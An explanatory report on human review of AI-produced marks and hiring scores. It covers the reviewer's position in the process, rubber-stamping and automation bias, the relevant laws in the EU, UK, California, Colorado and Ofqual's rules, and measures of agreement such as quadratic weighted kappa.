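# Human review of AI output in education and business

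## What human review of AI output involves

In human review of AI output, a person examines something an AI system has produced and can accept, change or reject it. The output may be a mark on an essay, a score for a job applicant, an alert about a student's behaviour, a drafted letter or an action such as a refund. Schools, universities, exam bodies and companies use AI for all of these and assign people to check the results. Many of them call this having a "human in the loop", a loose phrase. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, applies it to giving guidance, correcting errors and making the final decision. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post, complains that the phrase tells us very little about what the person can see, decide or change. That depends mostly on where in the process the person reviews the output.

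### An essay and a job application

Suppose a British university uses an AI system to mark essays. The system compares a student's essay with the mark scheme and proposes 58 out of 100, with comments. A lecturer opens the essay with the proposed mark beside it and either keeps the mark or replaces it. A reviewer's decision that replaces the AI's output is called an override.

The remaining steps belong to ordinary university marking and exist with or without AI. A colleague takes a sample of the essays and checks the marking. London Business School sends at least 10% of assessments through this step, and under Sheffield Hallam University's *Verification and Moderation* the colleague checks that the first marker applied the mark scheme properly and added up correctly. An external examiner, usually a senior academic from another university, then looks at work from across the range of results.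 According to Loughborough University's *How does the University ensure marking is consistent with national standards?*, that examiner must approve the final marks for the module. Last, the student sees the 58 and may dispute it, on whatever grounds the university allows. Several people could have changed the mark, but for most essays the lecturer is the only member of staff who ever looks at the essay and the mark together. (Exam boards in England must keep a person in the marking too, since Ofqual (2024), the regulator of school and vocational qualifications, does not accept AI as the sole marker.)

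*Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Everyone who meets the basic requirements, such as the right to work in the UK, takes an assessment that measures personality traits. A case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* covers a later stage of hiring, after software has scored the candidates. The recruiting manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

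The ICO considers those red rejections rubber-stamped, meaning that the manager approved them without examining them, so it treats them as decisions the software made alone. It contrasts them with the decisions of a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with the CVs also available, before deciding. Both examples come from the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence that over 30 employers volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026. This was not an audit and the sample is not random, so it cannot be used to estimate how common rubber-stamping is across the economy. But the ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers, and with 10,000 applicants for 100 posts, nearly all the decisions are rejections.

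### The parties

Both cases involve four parties. The provider develops the AI system and supplies it to others. The deployer, here the university or the employer, uses the system in its own work. The reviewer, usually an employee of the deployer, examines the individual output. The affected person is the student or the applicant.

Providers, deployers, reviewers and the people affected have very different powers. A provider can alter the system itself, sometimes without telling anyone. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, cites researchers who warn that the owners of commercial language models may change them without notice. So a deployer that tested its marking tool in the autumn may be using a somewhat different tool by the summer. The deployer decides how many outputs each reviewer gets, what the reviewer sees on screen and how much time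 they have. The reviewer can usually change only the case at hand, and the affected person can only ask for a change.

The provider and the deployer of an AI tool can both fail to take responsibility for how it is used. The ICO had earlier noted that many providers of recruitment tools did not design or market their scores for making decisions. It then found employers using the scores to make decisions, though most of these employers believed the scores only supported a manager's decision.

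### Moderation, quality assurance and compliance review

People who check AI output do work of three kinds, which differ in what they check and in the standard they hold it to.

| Kind of work | What the person checks | When | Who | Against what standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation (of content or behaviour) | One flagged item, such as a message or an alert | Before the item takes effect, or soon after | A moderator or a trained member of staff | The rules of the platform, school or company |
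| Quality assurance | The accuracy of the whole process, usually through tests and samples | Before launch and at intervals afterwards | Subject specialists, second markers, technicians | Known correct answers, a mark scheme, an agreed error rate |
| Compliance review | Whether the process, including its human review, meets the rules | On a schedule, and after complaints or incidents | A compliance officer or auditor | Law, contracts and internal policy |

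"Moderation" can be ambiguous because British education uses the word for checking marks as well as for checking content. In London Metropolitan University's *Marking and Moderation Policy 2025 26*, internal moderation means that staff check marked work against the criteria to verify that markers have applied the same standards across a module. This is quality assurance of the marking, and it doesn't depend on anyone flagging an essay or suspecting a student. Content moderation checks whether a particular post or message breaks a rule. A school that uses one AI system to mark homework and another to scan pupils' messages will have staff doing both kinds of moderation, possibly under the same job title.

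The recruiter's review of a single applicant has no settled name, but it resembles content moderation in that one person reviews one output and decides immediately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places all such work in a layer of "real-time" oversight, below a "systemic" layer that corresponds roughly to quality assurance and a "compliance" layer. Its worked example is a system that scores recorded job interviews. One module transcribes what the applicant says, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, turns the transcript into a fit score from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which can lower the score, and the problem is worse for applicants whose first language is not English.

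In this example, the hiring manager checks the sound quality and transcription error rate for one applicant, and can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently. A technician watches how scores for different groups change over time, and can stop the scoring module. A compliance officer judges whether the problems that others report amount to unfair treatment, and can also stop the module and propose remedies. The three jobs cannot replace one another, because a manager with one bad recording cannot know that non-native speakers score lower in general, and a technician looking at a normal average will not notice one applicant's broken microphone. They work together only if people report what they find. Spreading the work also creates a risk that two designated overseers will each leave the problem to the other, which Gaube and colleagues found when they wrote out who was responsible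 for what in the hiring case.

### Four positions for the reviewer

A deployer can place a person at four points: before every release, at the exceptions, after release with a sample, or at the appeal.

If a person approves every output before release, nothing reaches the student or the applicant without a human decision. This takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes each, 10,000 applications would take one person 833 hours, or about 22 weeks of full-time work. Williamson sees no efficiency gain where a person reviews every response that an AI system has marked. The check also depends on the reviewer's attention. A lecturer who can see the AI's proposed mark starts from it, and the more cases are waiting, the more tempting it is to agree. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence automation bias. According to the University of Kent post, low-risk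 work makes the problem worse, because staff who must approve hundreds of routine recommendations stop scrutinising them, while everyone else is reassured that a person is there. One remedy in marking is for the person to mark the essay without seeing the AI's mark, with a second look if the two marks differ by much. That avoids the anchoring, but somebody still has to mark every essay.

Checking only exceptions takes less reviewing time. A routing rule sends some outputs to a person, perhaps those where the system reports low confidence or the essay is unusual, and the rest go out without review. The deployer has to build this rule and test it repeatedly. The reviewer doesn't see errors that the rule fails to pick out. These are likely to include confident mistakes, because the confidence that current AI systems report does not necessarily match their accuracy. Williamson also raises a concern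 about fairness. Unless the question has an objectively right answer, students whose work goes to a person are in practice assessed on slightly different criteria from everyone else. A routing rule can also develop without anyone choosing it. A manager who studies the candidates the software marks green and skims those it marks red is reviewing exceptions under an informal rule, which directs the manager's attention to the people the software already favours.

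In sampling after release, outputs take effect at once and a person later checks some of them. This is cheap and can measure how well the process works, but it does little for people whose cases are not sampled. Suppose 4 essays in a batch of 200 have badly wrong marks and a reviewer draws 20 at random. The sample will miss all four about 65% of the time. If the reviewer does find an error, the deployer must decide how many earlier outputs to recheck. Williamson asks whether one inappropriate mark that nobody can explain would oblige an exam board to re-mark every response. If so, the first serious error found would wipe out the saving. Universities that moderate marks also use samples, but they draw them before the marks become final, so they can still correct the whole cohort's marks.

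A reviewer who decides appeals sees only the outputs that somebody has contested. This usually costs the deployer less per output than other kinds of review, largely because the affected person finds the error. But it misses everyone who does not complain. Students rarely appeal against a mark that is too high. Applicants cannot easily contest a score they do not know about, and the ICO found that most of the privacy information it reviewed was too general to tell candidates how employers were using their data or automating decisions. The applicant with the broken microphone is told only that they were rejected. Many of the employers did have standard procedures for contesting a decision, which the ICO regards as a good basis to build on.

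Most sensible designs combine types of review according to what is at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing aggregate performance and monitoring for exceptions. It reserves individual approval, which takes the most work, for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, where an error would do the most harm.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

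Terms such as "human in the loop" were in use before offices and schools adopted them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces them to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and use force only on a human command.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) generalises that idea. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, and on the loop if the system produces outputs by default but the person can stop, change or override them. If outputs still go out when the reviewer is absent, the reviewer is on the loop. Small changes in design can move someone from one role to the other. For example, a manager is in the loop if software waits for their approval, but on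 the loop if it gives them ten minutes to object before it acts.

Approving every output before release is in-the-loop work. When people review only exceptions, they are in the loop for the cases that wait for them, and nobody is in the loop for the rest. Sampling outputs after release is delayed on-the-loop work, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous. It can improve later outputs but comes too late to change the one being reviewed. Baum and Laux don't count the review as asynchronous if the deployer holds the whole batch until the reviewer has finished, because the reviewer can still intervene in time. Appeals are harder to classify. As with a switch, the decision stands unless someone intervenes, but the intervention concerns a single case and comes after the decision has taken effect.

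Usage varies elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a category, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance, while *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux and counts periodic review as a form of "on the loop". Anyone reading a supplier's claim that a human is in the loop should probably ask which outputs are held until that person reviews them.

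A person on the loop who has the time, information and authority to intervene may protect people better than a person in the loop who approves every decision without real judgement. Baum and Laux argue that the second person is not overseeing anything. The manager who rejected the red candidates was strictly in the loop if no rejection could go out without the manager's click, but still reviewed nothing.

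### The two errors a reviewer can make

A reviewer can approve a bad output or overturn a good one. For example, a lecturer might leave an AI's mark of 58 on an essay that deserved 68, or lower a correct mark of 68 to 58. Discussions of human review tend to focus on bad outputs that reviewers approve, but Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, and overturning a good output is one way it does so.

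The arithmetic is worth doing once, with invented figures. An AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and corrects them properly, which leaves 20. The same reviewer overturns 4% of the 950 good outputs, which adds 38 new errors. The final count is 58, so the review has made the results slightly worse. More generally, write e for the share of outputs that are wrong, c for the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w for the share of good outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

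e × c > (1 − e) × w.

With the figures above, w has to stay below about 3.2%. If the AI system improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the reviewer still catches 60% of them, w has to stay below about 0.6%. As the system becomes more accurate, fewer careless overrides are enough to make review harmful, so a reviewer who used to help may start to do harm even if they review exactly as before.

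Counting errors equally is a simplification, because wrongly rejecting a good applicant and wrongly interviewing a weak one harm different people to different degrees. A deployer that considers one of these errors more serious should give it more weight in the inequality, and may reasonably accept more errors in total to avoid the serious kind.

Both errors are hard to notice afterwards. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and an unnecessary override looks the same in the records as a conscientious one.

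## When the law requires a person, and what that person must be able to do

None of the main laws on human review limits how many errors a reviewer may miss or introduce. They regulate the conditions of the review instead: what the reviewer knows, what they can see and whether they can change the result. (Liability for harm and compulsory bias audits come under other laws.)

The legal effect of human involvement varies by law. EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules put special conditions on decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation avoids those conditions if it can show real human involvement, so it has a reason to call its review meaningful. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law can apply even when a person makes the final decision, and they require the organisation to provide human review.

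### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists most of these by use. The education entries cover AI that decides on admissions, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education a person should get, or detects cheating in tests. The employment entries cover AI that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. They also cover AI that informs decisions on promotion or dismissal, monitors performance, or allocates tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits. Other entries include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

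AI systems that mark essays or screen CVs are therefore high-risk, while a tool that drafts customer letters usually is not. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so it is unavailable to most systems that score applicants.

Article 14 binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

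- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each output before release, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. A university could comply by having a person monitor the system, if that person could really intervene.

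Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A provider has failed if its marking system offers no way to change a mark. Where the system does allow changes, the failure is the university's if it discourages lecturers from making them or never trains its lecturers.

Neither article applies to these systems yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amendment that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for everything in Annex III. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that assess systems were not ready. The core obligations did not change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

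The amendment also softened Article 4, which has applied to all providers and deployers since February 2025, whatever the risk of their systems. They previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, and the Future of Privacy Forum points to a new sentence under which they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A school that runs a short course could probably satisfy Article 4 even if the teacher who checks the AI's marks learned little from it. From December 2027, the same school would fall short of Article 26, which requires the particular person who oversees the system to be competent.

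### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Examples in the regulation include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment in which no person intervenes. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

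Article 22 can still apply to a decision that a person signs at the end. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must not be "a token review", according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Under their guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, largely for breaking this rule. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. "These decisions should first have been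 reviewed by a human," the Dutch authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The timing of the review matters because a driver loses income from the moment the account closes. Uber has appealed.

The EU's Court of Justice widened Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated scores and banks decided on loans, so SCHUFA could argue that it made no decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the bureau would disclaim the decision and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court did not quantify "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

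The same reasoning probably applies beyond credit. If a testing company scores applicants and a university or employer turns down nearly everyone below a certain score, the company may itself be making automated decisions, even if a staff member signs each rejection letter. The European Commission has since proposed to rewrite Article 22. A draft circulated among member states dropped the change, which the digital rights group EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

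### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. A UK organisation may now generally let a machine make a significant decision alone, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special category data such as health or ethnicity. These limits would probably apply to a university whose AI system took a student's disability into account when marking.

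Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it allows ministers to declare by regulation whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement.

For now the fullest account of the test is draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should examine every decision early enough to affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind each decision. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have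 had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either. The guidance lists awarding grades and recruitment among the decisions that may be significant, and tells organisations to record how the person took part.

Not every automated outcome counts as a decision in this sense. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO considers that a person made the decision. By the same logic, an employer that automatically screens out people with no right to work in the UK is probably just applying its own rule. An automated prediction of which applicants will do well in the job, by contrast, is a judgement about them.

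The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* also distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Involvement happens during the decision and determines whether the rules on automated decision-making apply. Intervention is the review that someone can ask for after a machine has decided alone, so even a good appeals process cannot turn an automated decision into a human one.

The guidance dates from 31 March 2026 and is not final. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases.

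### California and Colorado

Rules in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover education, employment, lending, housing and healthcare, and Colorado adds insurance and essential government services. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) shows that the rules differ a good deal in whom they bind. California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. The underlying privacy act covers for-profit businesses, so most universities are outside it. Colorado's law has no exemption based on size and includes nonprofits.

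California regulates a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that doesn't meet this standard must give notice before using the system, explain the decision on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. A large exception covers tools that only assess how well someone would perform, for an admission or hiring decision, and that work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A business using such a tool doesn't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal.

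Colorado repealed and replaced its 2024 AI act on 14 May 2026, before the act had taken effect, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. The new law covers technology that makes, guides or assists a consequential decision, if the output materially influences the result. A person who receives an adverse result can ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide only as far as is commercially reasonable. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the reviewer must be trained for the review, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider primary evidence, have information about the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors, and not default to the system's output. Colleges may not need a new process, because existing procedures under the federal student records law can satisfy the duty,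 according to CITI Program's *What Senate Bill 26-189 Means for Organizations*.

The detailed rules were still in draft when the state attorney general held a hearing on them on 26 October 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), a news report, describes enforcement as suspended because of the AI company xAI's lawsuit against the earlier act. Relying on this would be risky, because in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline for compliance.

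The interim draft rules presume that an AI output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it and the decision agreed with it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that this confuses correlation with causation. It argues that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the tool still triggers the presumption, which penalises accurate tools and removes a reason to review at all.

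The Chamber has a point, because an excellent reviewer will agree about 95% of the time with a tool that is right 95% of the time. But a reviewer who approves everything without checking will also agree with the tool, and usually only the deployer has the evidence to distinguish the two. The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, so the main burden in practice may be keeping that evidence.

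### Exam marking in England

Ofqual's rule is stricter than the laws above but narrower in scope. It applies to regulated qualifications, which include GCSEs, A levels and many vocational awards, but not to university degrees or everyday homework. Ofqual told exam bodies in September 2023 that using AI as a sole marker breaks its regulations, as Tes' *Exams* reports. Ofqual (2026) repeated this in January 2026, saying that marking decisions require human judgement and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair. It sees promise in using AI for quality assurance and for training markers. Ofqual issued a new version of its wider AI policy on 16 July 2026, which an exam body should read before relying on the January wording.

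The rule that AI cannot be the sole marker follows partly from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who uses criteria to judge what level a learner has reached. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from an awarding body, applies the rule both to work that schools and colleges mark themselves and to work that goes to an exam board. Simple computer marking can continue, because Ofqual does not count a system as AI if human experts have clearly set its marking matrix and it cannot adapt beyond that. The ICO treats the shop's rule about payment cards in much the same way.

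How much human marking is enough is unsettled. Most statements of the rule forbid AI as the "sole" marker, but at one point Williamson writes that AI as a "sole or primary" marker would not comply. The wording matters when AI marks every script and examiners second-mark a portion. The AI is arguably not the sole marker of the batch, but it is the sole marker of every script that no examiner opened. Williamson calls the type and degree of human involvement a key regulatory question but does not answer it. The safest reading is that a person must judge each script.

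### The shared test

Apart from Ofqual, which has not published a list of conditions, these regimes describe the reviewer in similar terms.

| Regime | What the reviewer knows | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's abilities and limits, and the danger of automation bias | Output they can interpret correctly | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | While the system is in use |
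| GDPR Article 22 | Enough to be competent to change the decision | All the relevant data | Change the decision | Before the decision takes effect |
| UK draft guidance | The system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The data and factors behind the decision | Alter the decision at their discretion | Before the decision takes effect |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Make or change the decision | During the decision |
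| Colorado | Enough, through training, to carry out the review | Primary evidence, plus the system's inputs, limits and main factors | Approve, modify or override | After an adverse result, on request |

A reviewer therefore needs knowledge, information and authority. They also need time, because nobody can consider primary evidence or analyse other relevant information without reading it. These regimes imply the need for time but set no minimum, so it is the easiest condition to neglect. An organisation can document knowledge and authority with a training certificate and a job description, but showing that the reviewer had enough time takes a calculation that many organisations never do. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

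Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. A professor with full authority and enough time still cannot review a mark without seeing the essay. If only the head office can change a rejection, a clerk cannot review it, even with the whole file.

### A clerk who approves 300 outputs a day

For many kinds of output, reviewing 300 a day is reasonable. A clerk who confirms the category of supplier invoices is not making significant decisions about people, so the rules on reviewers don't apply.

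Suppose instead that the outputs are rejections of job applicants. Working seven and a half hours without a break, the clerk has 90 seconds for each. At an ordinary reading speed, the clerk can read about 360 words in that time, which might cover a short CV but not the applicant's answers as well, and leaves no time to think. If the outputs were marks on 1,500-word essays, reading a single day's batch would take more than 30 hours.

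The employer might reply that the clerk spends ten seconds on obvious cases to save time for difficult ones. This is reasonable when a fact about the applicant settles the case, such as not having a driving licence that the job requires. But if a case is obvious only because the software gave it a low score, the software made the decision. The employer should therefore be able to say which fact, other than the score, settled each quick rejection.

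In the UK, the employer can accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, unless the limits on special category data prevent this. This might be better for applicants than a sham review, since they would learn how the decision was made and could contest it. An employer in the EU would need to qualify for one of the three exceptions in Article 22. From December 2027, it would also have to assign a competent person to oversee the screening system, whether or not the decisions were automated.

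### A manager who sees only the score

Even a well-trained, senior manager with plenty of time cannot check a fit score of 41 if they see nothing else. They can only agree with it or overrule it on a hunch. Such a review fails California's requirement to analyse other relevant information and would not satisfy Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence. In the EU, it looks like the SCHUFA case, because the manager will almost inevitably draw strongly on the score.

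A manager can sometimes decide properly from very little information. In one example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager looks at the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The manager has only a few clock times, but these are the primary evidence, and she can check them and ask the employee for an explanation. A fit score, by contrast, is a prediction that someone else's model makes from evidence the manager cannot see. This difference is presumably why UK law draws attention to profiling.

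To fix the problem, the employer has to put the applicant's answers and CV on the same screen as the score, explain what the score measures, and give the reviewer time to read. Access alone is not enough. In the ICO's red, amber and green case, the manager could open every candidate's answers but still rejected those rated red after a glance.

### A panel that reviews rejections but not acceptances

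Many organisations would consider it humane to have people review only adverse decisions, because this puts reviewers' time where people stand to lose most. This design fits Colorado's law best, since only an adverse result gives someone the right to a review there. Elsewhere, the rules can also cover favourable decisions, which this design leaves unreviewed. The UK's definition of a significant decision for employers and universities does not require the effect to be adverse, whereas the parallel definition for law enforcement in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does. An automatic job offer or university place can therefore be a solely automated significant decision, for which the organisation has to provide the safeguards. California's rules cover providing an opportunity as well as denying one. In a regulated exam the design does not comply, because Ofqual's rule applies to high marks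 as much as low ones.

The panel may also have less power than it appears to. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, the software immediately fills all 100, and the panel then reviews the other 900. It finds 15 who should have got in, but no places are left. The panel has the training, the files, the time and, on paper, the authority, but it cannot change the result. The organisation can avoid this by holding the offers until the panel has finished, or by keeping some places back. Holding the offers also lets the panel compare applicants just above and below the cut-off, which it must do to judge whether a rejected applicant deserved a place more than an accepted one.

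## Testing AI output against human judgement

A deployer that wants to know how much human review an AI system needs should first measure how often the system is wrong, and in what way. For a marking system, two experienced markers each mark the same few hundred real scripts, drawn from across the range of marks. They work independently and don't see the AI's marks. The AI system marks the same scripts with the prompt and settings it will have in use. The deployer compares the AI's marks with each marker's, and the two markers' marks with each other. An employer can test an AI system's candidate scores in the same way by having two recruiters rate the same applications.

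Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for testing AI output in the setting where it will be used. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Agreement with human markers ranged from no better than chance to almost perfect.

### Three measures of agreement

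The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of scripts that get the same mark from the AI and the person. It ignores how large the disagreements are. Suppose a person and an AI system both mark 100 scripts from 0 to 2. Here are two possible results.

*Small misses*

| Human mark | AI gives 0 | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

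*Large misses*

| Human mark | AI gives 0 | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 15 |

Exact agreement is 80% in both tables. In the table with small misses, the AI is only one mark away from the person on the other 20 scripts. In the table with large misses, the AI gives full marks to ten scripts that the person gave zero, and zero to ten that the person gave full marks.

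Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) shows the difference. It compares the actual disagreement with the amount that would arise by chance if both markers kept their overall numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s but gave them out at random. It also penalises large disagreements most:

QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) ÷ Σ(w × E), where w = (i − j)² ÷ (K − 1)².

For each cell of the table, O is the number of scripts, E is the number expected by chance, i is the human mark and j is the AI's mark. K is the number of possible marks. With three possible marks, the weight w is 0 when the marks match, ¼ when they are one apart and 1 when they are two apart.

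In both tables, the person and the AI each give 25 scripts a 0, 50 a 1 and 25 a 2. By chance, we would expect 25 × 25 ÷ 100 = 6.25 scripts in each of the two corner cells where the marks are two apart, and 25 × 50 ÷ 100 = 12.5 in each of the four cells where they are one apart. The expected weighted disagreement is therefore 2 × 6.25 × 1 + 4 × 12.5 × ¼ = 25. The actual weighted disagreement is 20 × ¼ = 5 in the first table, where the misses are small, and 20 × 1 = 20 in the second, where they are large. QWK is therefore 1 − 5/25 = 0.80 in the first table and 1 − 20/25 = 0.20 in the second. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

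The standardised mean difference shows whether the AI is harsh or lenient, which exact agreement and QWK do not. It is the AI's average mark minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human marks, which measures their spread. Some versions use the spread of both sets of marks. In both tables it is zero, because the errors cancel out. If the AI's only errors were to take one mark off each of ten scripts that the person gave a 2 and ten that the person gave a 1, exact agreement would still be 80% and QWK would still be 0.80, but the standardised mean difference would be −0.28.

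QWK also has a weakness, as *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out, because it depends on how the marks are distributed. Suppose the person and the AI each give 80 scripts a 1, ten a 0 and ten a 2, and 20 of the AI's marks differ from the person's by one mark. The errors are as small and as frequent as in the first table, but QWK falls to 0.50 because chance alone produces little disagreement when most scripts get the same mark.

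| Result | Exact agreement | QWK | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small misses | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Large misses | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Small misses, all too harsh | 80% | 0.80 | −0.28 |
| Small misses, marks bunched in the middle | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |

By convention, a QWK above 0.70 is acceptable for automated scoring and one above 0.80 is strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). Williamson cites more cautious guidelines from the American testing organisation ETS, under which no single threshold suits every exam and whoever sets one has to justify it for the particular use. A small test may not show whether a system meets a threshold. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) compared models on 50 essays, and the margin of error on QWK was typically about 0.18 either way.

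### Why the agreement between two people is the yardstick

Competent markers often disagree about an essay, so no system can match all of them. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which correlations between first and second markers on compulsory units of British psychology degrees ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70 between AI and human marks is good if two people reach only 0.65 on the same scripts, but poor if they reach 0.84.

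In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) compared AI models' marks with examiners' marks. They used 32,534 answers, each marked by two examiners, from mock GCSEs (the exams taken at about 16). In English, the examiners' quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, was 0.65 with each other, while the best model averaged 0.75 with the two of them. In maths the figures were 0.84 and 0.86, and in science 0.69 and 0.74. A model can agree with examiners better than they agree with each other because its marks can fall between theirs. If one examiner gives an essay 10 and the other gives it 14, a model that gives it 12 is closer to both. The researchers work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers, and the English result rests on only eight questions.

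Even when an AI system agrees with human examiners as closely as they agree with each other, its errors may do more harm than theirs. The ETS guidelines point out that two people disagree because of individual quirks, while a person and an AI system may also disagree because of a systematic difference. A student whose papers go to several examiners will probably get some harsh ones and some generous ones, but an AI system that scores the student's way of writing too low will do so on every paper.

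### Two tests on university essays

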